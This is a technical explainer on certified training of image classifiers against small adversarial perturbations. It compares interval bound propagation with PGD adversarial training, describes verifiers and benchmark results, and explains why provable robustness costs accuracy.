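# Certified training with small boxes, and why provable robustness lags adversarial training

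## What do adversarial training and certified training each optimise?

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a computer can later prove that they resist small changes to the input. These methods address a known weakness of image classifiers. Someone with access to a network can usually change the label it predicts for a picture by altering the picture too slightly for people to see. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

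Adversarial training, the older method, attacks the network throughout training and fits it to the attacked images with their correct labels. Certified training computes a guaranteed upper bound on the loss that any permitted change to an image could cause, and adjusts the weights to lower that bound. Adversarially trained networks keep more of their accuracy and resist known attacks well, but nobody can prove much about their robustness. Certified training makes such proofs possible but loses a good deal of accuracy. Much of the work since 2022 has tried to narrow that gap by mixing the two objectives.

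An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. For a perturbation radius ε, the full box around an image (an ℓ∞ ball) contains every input that differs from the image by at most ε in each coordinate. An adversarial example is a point in the full box that the classifier assigns to a wrong class.

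A margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of one wrong class, and the network is robust on an image if every margin stays positive throughout the box. The box contains too many points to test them all. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 coordinates, so if ε is two steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the box holds up to 5^3072 different 8-bit images.

### The min-max objective

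Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced that loss with the worst one inside the box:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in the full box of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label and L the loss. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the input in the box with the highest loss, which is called the worst-case loss. The trainer then chooses weights that make this loss low, which is the outer minimisation. Adversarial and certified training both try to lower the worst-case loss.

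The usual loss is cross-entropy, which equals ln(1 + exp(−m₁) + exp(−m₂) + …), where m₁, m₂, … are the margins against the wrong classes. If any margin is zero or negative, the loss is at least ln 2, about 0.693. A worst-case loss below 0.693 therefore proves that the image has no adversarial example in the box, but the worst-case loss is hard to compute.

### Why the inner maximum is out of reach

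Most networks in this literature use the ReLU activation, max(0, z), which is either on and passes its input z through, or off and returns zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming finds the smallest margin quickly. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verification has no general shortcut because it is NP-complete. An efficient algorithm for it would also solve every other problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently, and nobody knows such an algorithm. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three terms to be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause, because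 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 if any of the three terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum of the outputs for n clauses can reach n only if the formula has a solution, so an algorithm that decides which outputs a network can reach could also decide 3-SAT.

The first version of this proof had flaws. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction must force them to 0 or 1, but the component that Katz and colleagues added for this purpose also allows values in between. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) replaced it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They then showed the problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the hardness result to networks whose only activations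 are ReLUs.

Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, so the hardness comes from the on/off choices and not from the continuum of inputs. This hardness is worst-case, and Katz and colleagues did prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. But image classifiers are far bigger, and training would need the exact maximum for every image at every step, so training has to use an estimate of it, either from below or from above.

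### Adversarial training: a lower bound

Projected gradient descent (PGD) estimates the worst-case loss from below. It starts at a random point in the full box and repeats one update:

x ← Π( x + η · sign(∇ₓL) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each coordinate, the direction in which the loss rises. PGD moves every coordinate by a step η in that direction, and the projection Π clips the point back into the box. After a few steps, the trainer updates the weights as if the final point were the training image.

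PGD ends on a point in the box, so the loss it finds cannot exceed the maximum over the box. How close it comes to that maximum is an empirical question, and the evidence from Mądry and colleagues is fairly encouraging. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The researchers concluded that attacks using only gradients were unlikely to do much better, but conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist.

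Such points do exist, even in small networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) gives the example of a handwritten eight with ε = 0.1. PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts found no misclassified input in the box, but an exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a two. The basic weakness of minimising a lower bound is that the training loss can fall either because the network has become robust or because PGD has become worse at finding its mistakes, and the loss alone does not distinguish the two.

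### Certified training: an upper bound

An upper bound on the worst-case loss, by contrast, completes the proof if it is below 0.693. Of the widely used methods for computing such a bound, interval bound propagation (IBP), also known as the Box relaxation, requires the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer, and according to Gowal and colleagues this takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network.

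Describe a box by its centre c and its radius r, both vectors. A linear layer with weights W and bias b sends it to a box with

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values are there because each coordinate can move up or down, and the bound must allow for all of them pushing the same way at once. For a ReLU, IBP switches to the endpoints l = c − r and u = c + r and applies the function to each, which gives [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. ReLU never decreases, so no value in between can escape that interval. Every step is sound, meaning that no input in the box can violate the bounds, and so the final bounds are sound too.

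A network small enough to compute by hand shows where the method loses precision. Take one input x in [−1, 1], and let the margin of the correct class be

f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1).

Over this range x + 2 and x + 1 are never negative, so both ReLUs pass their inputs through and f(x) = (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1 everywhere. The network is therefore robust over the whole range. For IBP, the input box has centre 0 and radius 1. After the first layer, the two neurons have centres 2 and 1 and radius 1 each, which gives the intervals [1, 3] and [0, 2]. The ReLUs leave both intervals unchanged. The last layer has weights 1 and −1, so the output has centre 2 − 1 = 1 and radius 1 + 1 = 2. IBP returns [−1, 3], and because the lower end is negative, it fails to certify that the network is robust.

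The subtraction causes the loss of precision, not the ReLUs, since neither ReLU changes state. It could give −1 only if the first neuron were at its minimum, where x = −1, while the second was at its maximum, where x = 1. No single input does both, but computing a separate interval for each neuron discards the fact that both depend on the same x.

With one wrong class the loss is ln(1 + exp(−margin)). At the true margin of 1 it is 0.313, and this is also what PGD would report, because every point in the box has the same margin. At the IBP margin of −1 it is 1.313. In general,

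adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ IBP loss,

a chain that De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, use to relate the two ways of training. In the example it reads 0.313 ≤ 0.313 ≤ 1.313. Adversarial training minimises the left end of the chain, and certified training in its original form minimises the right end.

Unlike a low adversarial loss, a low IBP loss guarantees robustness. But IBP training also tries to shrink the spurious part of the bound, so it would keep changing the weights of the toy network even though that network has no adversarial examples. On real images, training to shrink this part lowers standard accuracy.

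Training with the full IBP loss from the start was unstable, so Gowal and colleagues raised ε slowly from zero to its target. They also mixed the IBP loss with the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image, shifting weight towards the IBP loss as training went on. They tightened the bound with almost no extra computation by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction that forms the margins, so that IBP bounds each margin directly instead of bounding two scores and subtracting the intervals.

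### Verifiers and branch-and-bound

After training, a separate program called the verifier tries to prove, for each test image, that the predicted class cannot change within the full box. An incomplete verifier computes a sound bound once and stops. If the bound is too loose, it returns no answer, even if the network is robust on that image. IBP is an incomplete verifier, and it fails on the toy network. A tighter incomplete method, such as the linear bounds of the CROWN family, expresses neurons as linear functions of the input instead of intervals. On the toy network, it carries x + 2 and x + 1 forward, subtracts them, and gets exactly 1.

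A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time. The standard design is branch-and-bound, which Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, set out as a common framework for earlier methods. For robustness it runs as follows:

1. Compute a sound lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If it is positive, the proof is done.
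2. Otherwise, look for an actual input with a negative margin. If one turns up, it is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. If neither happens, split the problem into cases and bound each case separately, which gives tighter bounds because each case allows less.
4. Discard every case with a positive lower bound, and keep splitting the rest until no cases remain or a counterexample appears.

One way to split the problem is to divide the input box. Cutting the toy network's range [−1, 1] into four equal pieces reduces the input radius to 0.25 and the output radius to 0.5, so IBP returns [0.5, 1.5] on each piece, which completes the proof. This works for one input coordinate but scales badly to thousands. For image networks, verifiers usually split on a ReLU whose state the bounds don't determine, and treat on and off as separate cases.

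Bunel and colleagues illustrate their framework with a network that computes y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), where both inputs lie in [−2, 2], and the task is to prove y > −5. Interval bounds allow each ReLU to reach 4, so they give only y ≥ −8. Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ completes the proof. If the sum is positive or zero, the second ReLU returns zero, and if it is negative, the first does, so y is at least −4 in both cases. However, each unresolved case can be split again, so the number of cases can double with every further ReLU.

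Most work on current verifiers aims to reduce the number of splits they need. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks α,β-CROWN first. It computes linear bounds on a graphics card, tightens them by gradient ascent, feeds the constraints from each split back into the bounds, and adds further constraints called cutting planes. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, August 2026) states that solving challenging properties within a reasonable time budget is still often infeasible.

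A network can be certified with different bounds from those used to train it, because a certificate is a statement about the finished function and any sound verifier may supply it. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained with IBP and certified with an exact mixed-integer solver, allowing ten minutes per image before falling back on a looser method. As branch-and-bound improved, people changed how they trained, because the training bounds need not be tight enough to certify the network if a more precise verifier is used afterwards. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) ran three verifiers of increasing precision on the same networks. The choice of verifier hardly mattered for networks trained with IBP on the full box, but it mattered a great deal for those trained on much smaller boxes, and only the branch-and-bound verifier could certify the most accurate of these well.

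### Three accuracies and the usual benchmarks

Papers in this field report up to three numbers for each network. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that it classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under a named attack, usually AutoAttack, a fixed suite of strong attacks. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust over the full box within a time limit, so a timeout counts as a failure.

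On the same test images and with the same ε, certified accuracy cannot exceed empirical robust accuracy. If a sound verifier certifies an image, the network classifies every point in that image's full box correctly. An attack can only return a point in that box, so it fails on every certified image. The true robust accuracy, which nobody can compute exactly for large networks, lies between the two numbers.

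Empirical and certified accuracy bound true robust accuracy more tightly for some networks than for others. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) retrained the main methods under common conditions. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, their IBP network reached 98.54% standard, 94.30% empirical robust and 93.80% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. Their PGD-trained network reached 99.43% standard and 93.83% empirical robust accuracy, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each, and they entered its certified accuracy as roughly zero. That zero reflects a lack of proofs rather than successful attacks, so the network's true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere below 93.83%.

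Nearly all comparisons use the same three datasets and a few radii. Mao and colleagues also trained a network on each dataset with no robustness objective. The standard accuracy of these networks is a useful baseline for measuring how much robust training reduces accuracy.

| Dataset | Images | Radius ε | Standard accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grey handwritten digits, 10 classes | 0.1 and 0.3 | 99.50% |
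| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs, 10 classes | 2/255 and 8/255 | 91.27% |
| TinyImageNet | Colour photographs, 200 classes | 1/255 | 47.96% |

The MNIST radii refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, so 0.3 is about 76 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. A digit on a plain background is still readable after a change that large. On photographs, even 8/255 is hard for certified training, and a method can lead at 2/255 and trail at 8/255, or the reverse.

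The network is nearly always CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network with ReLU activations. It is small for modern image recognition, and its ordinary accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 limits what any robust version is likely to reach.

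## How large is the gap, and what is it made of?

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the top-ranked adversarially trained network on RobustBench classifies 73.71% of test images correctly under attack. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on each network and ranks the networks by their lowest known accuracy under any attack. The best certified accuracy for a ReLU network is 35.84%, which is 37.87 points lower. The gap in standard accuracy is slightly larger, 93.68% against 53.69%. SortNet, an architecture designed for certification, reaches a certified accuracy of 40.39%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both certified accuracies and introduces the training method behind the 35.84%.

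A better attack can lower an empirical result, and RobustBench records several such cases. MeanSparse, in second place, adds a filtering step after the activations of the first-place network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack alone is 75.28%, which would be the record, but an attack adapted to the filter cut this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists it as the most robust network, at 75.28%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. By contrast, certified accuracy can only rise as verifiers improve, provided they are sound. *VanillaBench* also dates the leaderboard's 98 networks to 2018–2024, so a stronger one may exist elsewhere.

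### What the headline comparison mixes together

The scores of 73.71% and 35.84% come from different networks, training data and tests. The first network is WideResNet-94-16, which is 94 layers deep and 16 times as wide as the basic design. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) trained it with 300 million images from generative models. The second is a CNN7 trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 original training images. AutoAttack produced the first score, and a verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image produced the second.

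RobustBench has some comparisons that separate the effects of network size and data in adversarial training. It lists one 2021 method at three network sizes, each trained with 100 million generated images. Under attack, PreActResNet-18, the smallest, scores 58.50%, WideResNet-28-10 scores 63.38% and WideResNet-70-16 scores 66.10%, so size alone adds 7.60 points. The effect of data is harder to isolate because the training recipes also differ. The best WideResNet-70-16 without extra data scores 57.61%, and one trained with 50 million generated images scores 70.69%.

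The adversarially trained CNN7 that Melis and colleagues used scores well below all of these, at 41.99% under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for a ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, using a fast form of adversarial training with an attack that takes less compute. Of the 37.87 points in the headline gap, 31.72 lie between two adversarially trained networks, one huge and one small, and 6.15 remain when the architecture is the same.

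The 31.72-point headline gap is still relevant to judging certified training. If certified training could use larger networks and more data as well as adversarial training does, more compute could remove most of the gap. If it cannot, its failure to scale is one of the drawbacks of requiring provable robustness, and a comparison of small networks misses it.

How much network size matters also depends on the radius. At 2/255, the adversarially trained CNN7 scores 72.41% under AutoAttack, only 3.73 points below the 76.14% that *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports for a much larger WideResNet-28-10. However, the larger network was trained with a low-compute method that reaches just 42.43% at 8/255 on the same architecture, so a better method would probably widen the difference at 2/255.

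### The same network trained both ways

Melis and colleagues compared pairs of CNN7 networks. In each pair, the teacher had ordinary adversarial training, while the student learned from the teacher's outputs and an IBP loss at the same time. Both networks had the same layers and used the same dataset, so the comparison is a much cleaner test of the training objective than the leaderboard.

The verifier could not prove any teacher robust on any of the first ten inputs, so Melis and colleagues report the teachers' certified accuracy as about 0%. The table gives the other results, and its last two columns split the gap between the teacher's AutoAttack accuracy and the student's certified accuracy in two.

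| Setting | Standard accuracy, teacher → student | AutoAttack accuracy, teacher → student | Certified accuracy, student | Empirical robustness lost | Neither attacked nor proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 → 99.25 | 98.97 → 98.55 | 98.53 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 → 98.85 | 93.83 → 94.64 | 93.98 | −0.81 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 → 79.21 | 72.41 → 68.39 | 65.08 | 4.02 | 3.31 |
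| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 → 53.69 | 41.99 → 36.69 | 35.84 | 5.30 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 → 40.06 | 33.16 → 31.14 | 28.19 | 2.02 | 2.95 |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the 6.15-point gap consists of 5.30 points of lost empirical robustness and 0.85 points of undecided images. For these images, about 85 of the 10,000 in the test set, AutoAttack found no adversarial example and the verifier found no proof of robustness. Even a perfect verifier could raise this student's certified accuracy by at most 0.85 points, to 36.69%, so a much higher number requires training a different network.

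At smaller radii, undecided images account for more of the gap. They make up 3.31 of the 7.33 points at 2/255 and 2.95 of the 4.97 points on TinyImageNet, so a faster or more precise verifier could still help noticeably. Verification also took longer at the smaller radius. Certifying the CIFAR-10 student on a slice of an A100 graphics processor took about three days at 2/255 and ten hours at 8/255. Melis and colleagues gave the IBP loss a weight of 0.5 at 8/255 but only 0.01 at 2/255, and a network trained with so little emphasis on tight interval bounds leaves more work for branch-and-bound.

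The student's true robust accuracy is at most 6.15 points below the teacher's, because the teacher's is at most 41.99% and the student's is at least 35.84%. Nobody knows how far below 41.99% the teacher's true robust accuracy is. It could even be lower than the student's, although AutoAttack is strong enough that a figure far below 41.99% seems unlikely.

The size of the gap also depends on which teacher one picks. Melis and colleagues repeated the 8/255 experiment with four teachers that differed in their attack and training schedule:

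| Teacher | Teacher: standard | Teacher: AutoAttack | Student: standard | Student: AutoAttack | Student: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 240 epochs | 78.71 | 35.93 | 53.17 | 35.95 | 35.21 |
| PGD, 30 epochs | 76.14 | 42.55 | 53.90 | 36.52 | 35.61 |
| EDAC, 240 epochs | 78.95 | 42.48 | 53.49 | 36.46 | 35.60 |
| EDAC, 30 epochs | 73.55 | 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

An epoch is one pass through the training images, and EDAC is a variant of adversarial training. The gap between the teacher's AutoAttack accuracy and the student's certified accuracy ranges from 0.72 to 6.94 points. It is smallest with the first teacher because that teacher resists attacks poorly. Standard accuracy drops sharply in every row, by 19.86 to 25.54 points.

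### Standard accuracy takes the largest loss

In the three colour-image settings, the student loses more standard accuracy than robustness. At 8/255, it loses 19.86 points of standard accuracy and 6.15 points of robustness. The corresponding losses are 9.46 and 7.33 points at 2/255, and 6.72 and 4.97 points on TinyImageNet.

For comparison, a CNN7 with ordinary training has a standard accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, adversarial training lowers this accuracy by 2.60 points, and making the network certifiable lowers it by another 9.46. On TinyImageNet, the corresponding losses are 1.18 and 6.72 points. At these radii, a network can resist the known attacks with little loss of accuracy, and most of the loss comes from making its robustness provable. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the two losses are similar, at 17.72 and 19.86 points.

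The lost accuracy also limits certified accuracy directly, because a misclassified image can never count as certified. At 8/255 the student misclassifies 46.31% of the unperturbed test images. The verifier proves 66.8% of the student's correct classifications robust, while 57.1% of the teacher's remain correct under AutoAttack. The corresponding shares are 82.2% and 81.7% at 2/255, and 70.4% and 70.9% on TinyImageNet. So the student's share is about the same as the teacher's or higher. This may be partly because the student still classifies the easier images correctly but misclassifies the ones near a class boundary. The shares therefore do not imply that two thirds of any accuracy regained at 8/255 would also be certifiable.

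Large networks lose much less standard accuracy to adversarial training. On RobustBench, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% standard accuracy and one adversarially trained at 8/255 has 92.44%, a difference of 2.34 points. The robust network also trained on 20 million generated images, which is another advantage over a CNN7 besides its size. Across 96 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard, Bunzel found an average loss of 7.59 points relative to an ordinary network of the same or a related architecture. For the 41 networks compared with one of exactly the same architecture, the average was 7.92 points.

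### SortNet and other kinds of certificate

Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz-constrained networks provide certificates without interval bounds or branch-and-bound. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes a majority vote, and uses the size of the majority to calculate how much the image can change before the vote might change. A Lipschitz-constrained network limits how fast its scores can change as the input changes, so a large enough margin on the unperturbed image proves that small perturbations can't change the prediction.

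De Palma (2026) points out in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that smoothing certificates are probabilistic and that both techniques work best for ℓ2 perturbations. An ℓ2 limit applies to the overall length of the change, not to each coordinate.

SortNet belongs to the Lipschitz-constrained family but aims to certify the full box. It builds on neurons that measure ℓ∞ distance, each of which stores a list of numbers and returns the largest difference between its input and that list in any coordinate. If no input coordinate moves by more than ε, the neuron's output cannot move by more than ε either, and the same holds after any number of such layers. In the worst case, the correct class's score falls by ε and a wrong class's score rises by ε. A single evaluation of the network therefore certifies the image if the correct class leads every other class by more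 than 2ε, or about 0.063 at ε = 8/255.

This design works well at large radii on CIFAR-10 and less well elsewhere. At 8/255, SortNet has 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy, beating the best ReLU student on both. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is 56.94%, against 65.08% for the student, and on TinyImageNet it is 18.18% against 28.19%. Its lead at 8/255 shows that about 4.55 of the 37.87 points in the headline gap come from ReLU networks and how people train them, not from deterministic certification itself.

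### What larger networks and more data do

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effect of scale on adversarial training. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted the test loss with a formula of the form

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that no amount of growth removes.

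With good images, the fit implies that parameters (N) and data (D) should increase at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and 70.69% under AutoAttack, was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a 79-million-parameter network on more data, and it scored 71.59%. A bigger run then gave the 73.71%.

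The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while the record network took a little over 10²¹. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) likewise found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

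One reason for the plateau may be that some attacked images no longer show what their label says. Three members of Bartoldson's team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy on all the attacked images would be 90.46%, assuming people would get the rest right. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the object had become unrecognisable or the picture now seemed to show a different class. Three colleagues' judgments of attacks on one network are thin evidence for a precise limit. But if such images exist, 100% certified accuracy at 8/255 would not be a sensible goal, because a certificate requires the same label for every point in the full box, including any that people would label differently.

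The standard comparisons in certified training reveal little about the effect of scale. Melis and colleagues used only CNN7 and the original training images, to match the recent literature. Certified accuracy at 8/255 has improved slowly. RobustBench includes a certifiable five-layer network published in 2020, with 44.73% standard and 32.24% certified accuracy, and the best ReLU result of 2026 has a certified accuracy only 3.60 points higher. The best adversarially trained networks improved from 44.04% accuracy under attack in 2018 to 73.71% in 2024, with much larger networks and, later, generated data.

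A little evidence suggests that generated data helps other certifiable architectures. *LipShiFT* (2025) describes a Lipschitz-constrained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. On CIFAR-10, adding generated images raised its standard accuracy from 71.8% to 73.7% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 65.0% to 66.5%. The AutoAttack results use an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, a much weaker perturbation than the full box at 8/255, and none of these results is direct evidence about IBP training.

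The largest datasets differ as well. Bunzel counts 30 adversarially trained networks for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with an average of 46.69% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The hardest dataset in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, at a radius of only 1/255.

Certified training has stayed with small networks more because of verification time and the error in IBP bounds than because of training time. With M attack steps, adversarial training takes about M + 1 times as long per batch as ordinary training, and the student's training takes about M + 2 times as long, plus one evaluation of the teacher. Verification can take far longer. A limit of 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images allows up to 116 days of computation, and a larger network gives branch-and-bound more ReLUs to split. Depth also makes training harder,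 because the error in the IBP bounds grows from layer to layer and the training loss includes that error.

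## Why does training for proof cost accuracy, and why do tighter bounds not help?

Most ReLUs in an adversarially trained network are unstable under interval bounds, meaning that their input bounds over the full box contain zero, so they could be on or off. Müller and colleagues counted unstable ReLUs in CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 after three kinds of training: PGD, IBP on the full box, and their own method SABR, which computes IBP bounds only for a small box near an adversarial example. The table gives the percentage of unstable ReLUs, averaged over layers and test images.

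| Training | On at a single image | On throughout the full box | Off throughout the full box | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 36.5 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 65.5 |
| SABR | 35.9 | 34.3 | 62.0 | 3.67 |
| IBP | 26.2 | 25.6 | 73.2 | 1.18 |

The PGD and SABR networks have almost the same share of active ReLUs on a single image, but the PGD network has about 18 times as many unstable ReLUs over the full box.

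An unstable ReLU loosens the verifier's bounds. A stable ReLU is linear over the whole box, so a method that tracks linear bounds can pass through it without error. If the input of an unstable ReLU ranges over [l, u], the verifier has to enclose the kink between straight lines. The usual upper line rises from 0 at l to u at u, and at an input of zero it lies −lu/(u − l) above the true value. For the range [−1, 1], one ReLU contributes an error of up to 0.5, and the errors from thousands of ReLUs can add up in later layers.

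Branch-and-bound can remove such an error only by splitting the ReLU, and CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10 images. If the averages in the table held for the whole network, about 150,000 of them would be unstable after PGD training, 8,400 after SABR and 2,700 after IBP. The verifier does not have to split them all. For IBP networks, the bounds are usually good enough before any split, so the choice of verifier hardly matters.

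The 65.5% overstates the instability, because Müller and colleagues counted unstable ReLUs with IBP bounds, and tighter bounds would show some of them to be stable. But tighter bounds alone are not enough to prove such networks robust. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with PGD at ε = 0.3. It reached 98.2% standard accuracy and 91.0% under a PGD attack, yet the best of five bounding methods certified only 11.9% of the images. Certified training raised this share to between 69.8% and 86.8% for the same architecture, depending on the method.

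### How errors multiply from layer to layer

IBP leaves so many ReLUs undecided because its intervals widen quickly through the network. If every input to a linear layer has radius r, a neuron's output has radius r times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Müller and colleagues call this factor the growth rate and put it between 10 and 100 for most layers. ReLU layers shrink the intervals, since an interval below zero collapses to zero, but without IBP training the linear layers widen them more than the ReLU layers shrink them. The rates multiply, so the radius grows exponentially with depth. It also grows faster than linearly with the radius of the input box.

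IBP training reduces interval growth mostly in the early layers. In the PGD network, the first two layers have mean growth rates of 4.56 and 11.88, so together they widen the intervals about 54-fold, ignoring the ReLUs. The same two layers widen them 2.3-fold in the SABR network and 1.6-fold in the IBP network. In the last layer, however, the mean rate is higher in the IBP network (97.20) than in the PGD network (40.07), so IBP training does not simply make all the weights small.

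The IBP network also has more of its ReLUs off at a single image, 73.8% compared with 63.5% in the PGD network. A ReLU that is off throughout the box outputs an interval of zero width, which tightens the bounds. But it also passes on no information about the image, which probably reduces accuracy.

A small change to the toy network from the first section shows why the IBP loss pushes neurons out of use. Let

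f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − v · ReLU(x + 1),

with x in [−1, 1] and v between 0 and 1. The earlier network had v = 1. Both ReLUs stay on, so f(x) = (1 − v)x + 2 − v, and the smallest margin is 1, whatever v is. IBP computes a centre of 2 − v and a radius of 1 + v, so its lower bound is 1 − 2v. Reducing v from 1 to 0 raises that bound from −1 to 1 and cuts the IBP loss from 1.313 to 0.313, although the true worst-case margin never changes. Gradient descent on the IBP loss will therefore remove the second neuron from the calculation.

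The toy network does not need that neuron, but an image classifier may use the difference between two neurons to separate two classes. IBP penalises this difference whenever both neurons depend on the same pixels. It over-regularises because the training loss cannot distinguish a vulnerable network from one whose neurons cancel each other out.

### Propagation tightness

The width of the output intervals does not show how much of it is error, because a network that responds strongly to its input has wide exact bounds too. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, therefore divide the exact radius by the IBP radius and call the ratio propagation tightness. For a network of linear layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_L and no ReLUs, it is

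T = (|W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε) / (|W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε),

with one ratio for each output. The numerator multiplies the matrices first, so positive and negative effects of the same input can cancel. The denominator takes absolute values first, as IBP does, and nothing cancels. If T is 1, IBP is exact, and if T is close to 0, the interval is nearly all error. The toy network has T = (1 − v)/(1 + v), which is 0 for v = 1, one third for v = ½ and 1 for v = 0.

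For a ReLU network, Mao and colleagues delete the neurons that are off at a given image and apply the formula to the linear function that remains. The result is exact for a small enough box. On a small MNIST network, the method's mean error relative to an exact solver stayed below 0.5% up to ε = 0.05 and reached 2.2% at ε = 0.1. They argue that only about 1% of ReLUs are typically unstable. That fits the IBP network in the table above but not the PGD network, so the tightness values for large adversarially trained networks are less certain.

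### What it takes to make IBP exact

IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network only if, for each input and output, all paths between them through the hidden neurons have the same sign. Networks without negative weights meet this condition, but they perform poorly. Other networks can meet it too, but it strongly restricts what they can compute. If no weights or products are zero, the signs of one row and one column of the overall matrix determine all the others, so in a 10 by 10 matrix only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely.

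Untrained networks are very far from this condition. With random Gaussian weights, the expected exact radius divided by the expected IBP radius for a two-layer linear network with d hidden neurons is

√π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function. For large d this is close to √(π/2d). The exact radius depends on a sum of d terms with random signs, which grows like √d, while IBP adds up their absolute values, which grow like d. For d = 500 the ratio is 0.056. Each further pair of layers can multiply it by another factor of this size, so the bound for six layers of that width is about 0.0002. Changing the scale of the random weights makes no difference, because it changes both radii equally.

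Mao and colleagues also prove that IBP training raises tightness in linear networks, but only under strong conditions. All input-output pairs must have the same tightness, and a change in the weights must have a much smaller relative effect on the exact radii than on the IBP radii. The ICLR version, published under the same title (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2024), required the effect on the exact radii to be at most half the effect on the IBP radii, in relative terms. A revised version makes the permitted factor depend on M, the most by which the network can multiply the radius of its input box. Under that version, a factor of one half is enough only if M is at most one third, which means the network shrinks every perturbation to a third of its size or less. The theorem therefore describes a tendency in simplified networks and does not guarantee it for CNN7.

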